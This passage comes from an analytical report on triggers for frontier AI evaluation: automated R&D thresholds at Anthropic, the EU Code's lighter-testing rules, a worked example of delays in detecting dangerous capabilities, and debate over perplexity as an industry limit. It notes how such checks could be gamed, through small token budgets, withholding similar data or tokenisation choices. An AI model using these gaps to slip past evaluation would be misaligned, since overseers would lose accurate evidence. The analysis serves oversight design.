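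By November, Anthropic and outside evaluators were reaching different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the review, went further and concluded from METR's public findings that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed.

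Four days later, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

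The difference could affect who checks the evidence. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold. Read literally, this requirement might not apply to a determination based on future models. METR had already examined the company's research by agreement, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot easily judge for themselves when the threshold was crossed.

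### When the EU Code allows lighter evaluation

Developers who sign the EU Code agree to do a full risk assessment before they put a covered model on the market. Between full assessments, they can run lighter tests that do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation. They choose when to run these tests, such as after a certain time, at a stage of training, or when more people get access. If the tests, monitoring or reports of serious incidents raise concerns, the developer has to widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

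The Code also relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed (the reference model). The developer must know the reference model well and must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark. If the new model qualifies, the developer does not need to bring in independent evaluators.

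This benchmark condition is clearer than anything in Google's or Anthropic's framework, but the newer model in the previous section's invented example could still meet it. If the light benchmark used a small token budget, that model would score slightly below the older one and so meet the condition, despite being far more capable with a larger budget. The developer would have to recognise the problem under one of the other conditions.

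The Code requires a safety margin that allows for errors such as weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. It does not set the size of the margin, so two developers with the same score could apply different margins. Each developer makes its own decision, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and impose fines under the AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains its basis for handling the most serious risks.

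### How misdirected tests delay detection

A trigger is useful only if its tests measure the right capabilities. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han present a theoretical model that compares the true level of danger over time with the level that testing has revealed. Testing can fail by underestimating the danger or by detecting too late that a model has crossed a threshold. They attribute these failures to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between companies.

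A simple example shows how large the delay can be. Suppose a model crosses a danger threshold, and every test run aimed at the dangerous skill then has a 10% chance of revealing it. The evaluator can afford ten runs a month and uses a predictor to divide them between areas of risk. With *k* runs a month aimed at the dangerous skill, the chance of detecting it in any one month is

1 − 0.9^*k*.

The average wait is one month divided by that chance.

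| Runs per month aimed at the dangerous skill | Chance of detection each month | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 10% | 10 months | 29 months |
| 0 | 0% | never | never |

If the predictor wrongly rates the dangerous skill as unlikely and gives it one run a month, the evaluator takes ten months on average to notice that the model has it. The total amount of testing is the same in every row. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, newer models would by then manage tasks more than four times as long. (The example keeps the chance of detection fixed. It would probably rise with newer models, which would shorten the longest waits.)

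Developers could reduce the delay by testing more often or reserving runs for areas that the predictor rates as safe. Competition makes both harder because testing postpones a release. Developers could also look for a signal that appears earlier than capability test results, which is part of the appeal of a measure OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gives a probability of *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token that actually appears, then over *N* tokens

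log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

The pretraining loss that scaling laws predict is lower when a model's predictions are better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He argued that most of the techniques used to build AI products use intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, progress in pretraining gives warning of many later abilities at once.

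OpenAI also published its own record, measured on unseen text from its internal code. The figures in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the announcement. The last column converts them into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
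| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The drawback of publishing these figures is that competitors can see how far OpenAI has got. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed them as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining is still improving.

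*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

The factor of seven is only a rough measure of acceleration. The first line falls by only about 0.07, less than the drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it averages a quick early improvement with a long period in which the released models improved little. The second line covers less than a year. But standard scaling laws suggest that progress should slow, so even a much smaller acceleration would be a reason to test sooner.

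On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit.

### The case for and against a limit on perplexity

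Perplexity has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it during pretraining, before building agent software or recruiting trial participants. The result does not depend on clever prompts or a token budget, and refusals do not affect it.

Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law covers models above 10²⁶. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate as one of several measures to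 track. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing development but thinks it is much better than compute alone.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure, but argued against relying on it. His first objection is that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI itself notes that reasoning step by step does not reduce perplexity. A larger token budget does not reduce it either, though it let the models in AISI's tests handle much longer hacking tasks.

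An average over a large body of text is also a poor measure of specialised knowledge. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a dangerous skill, and further training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. Log-perplexity falls by (ln 90)/100,000, or 0.000045. At the rate METR measured for 2026, ordinary progress produces a fall of that size in about two and a half hours. OpenAI's test text is computer code, which may be even less informative about virology.

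Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could make its model look worse at prediction by leaving material similar to the test text out of pretraining and teaching the same skills afterwards. The measure also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. A common standard could remove the token problem by dividing the loss by the number of characters, but it would also need a test text that every company could use and none could train on.

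His third objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make the model a much better agent without improving its predictions of text. The limit would then become less informative because companies were obeying it. Pachocki's argument that pretraining supplies most of the intelligence may describe past progress well, but we can't infer from it how companies would behave once pretraining was restricted.

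These objections are much stronger against using perplexity to skip tests than against using it to start them. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to begin costly evaluations early, even though it does not show which dangers to look for. If loss stays the same, the model may still have become more dangerous through post-training, tools or a larger token budget, so a developer would need other evidence before skipping a test.

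Even if the trigger only starts testing, it needs a margin for the time the tests take. Suppose companies agreed on a limit of 0.70 and required the results of a human trial before any developer went below it. If the trial took a year from planning to results, a developer would have to start it at about 0.72 under the old trend and at about 0.86 under the 2026 trend.
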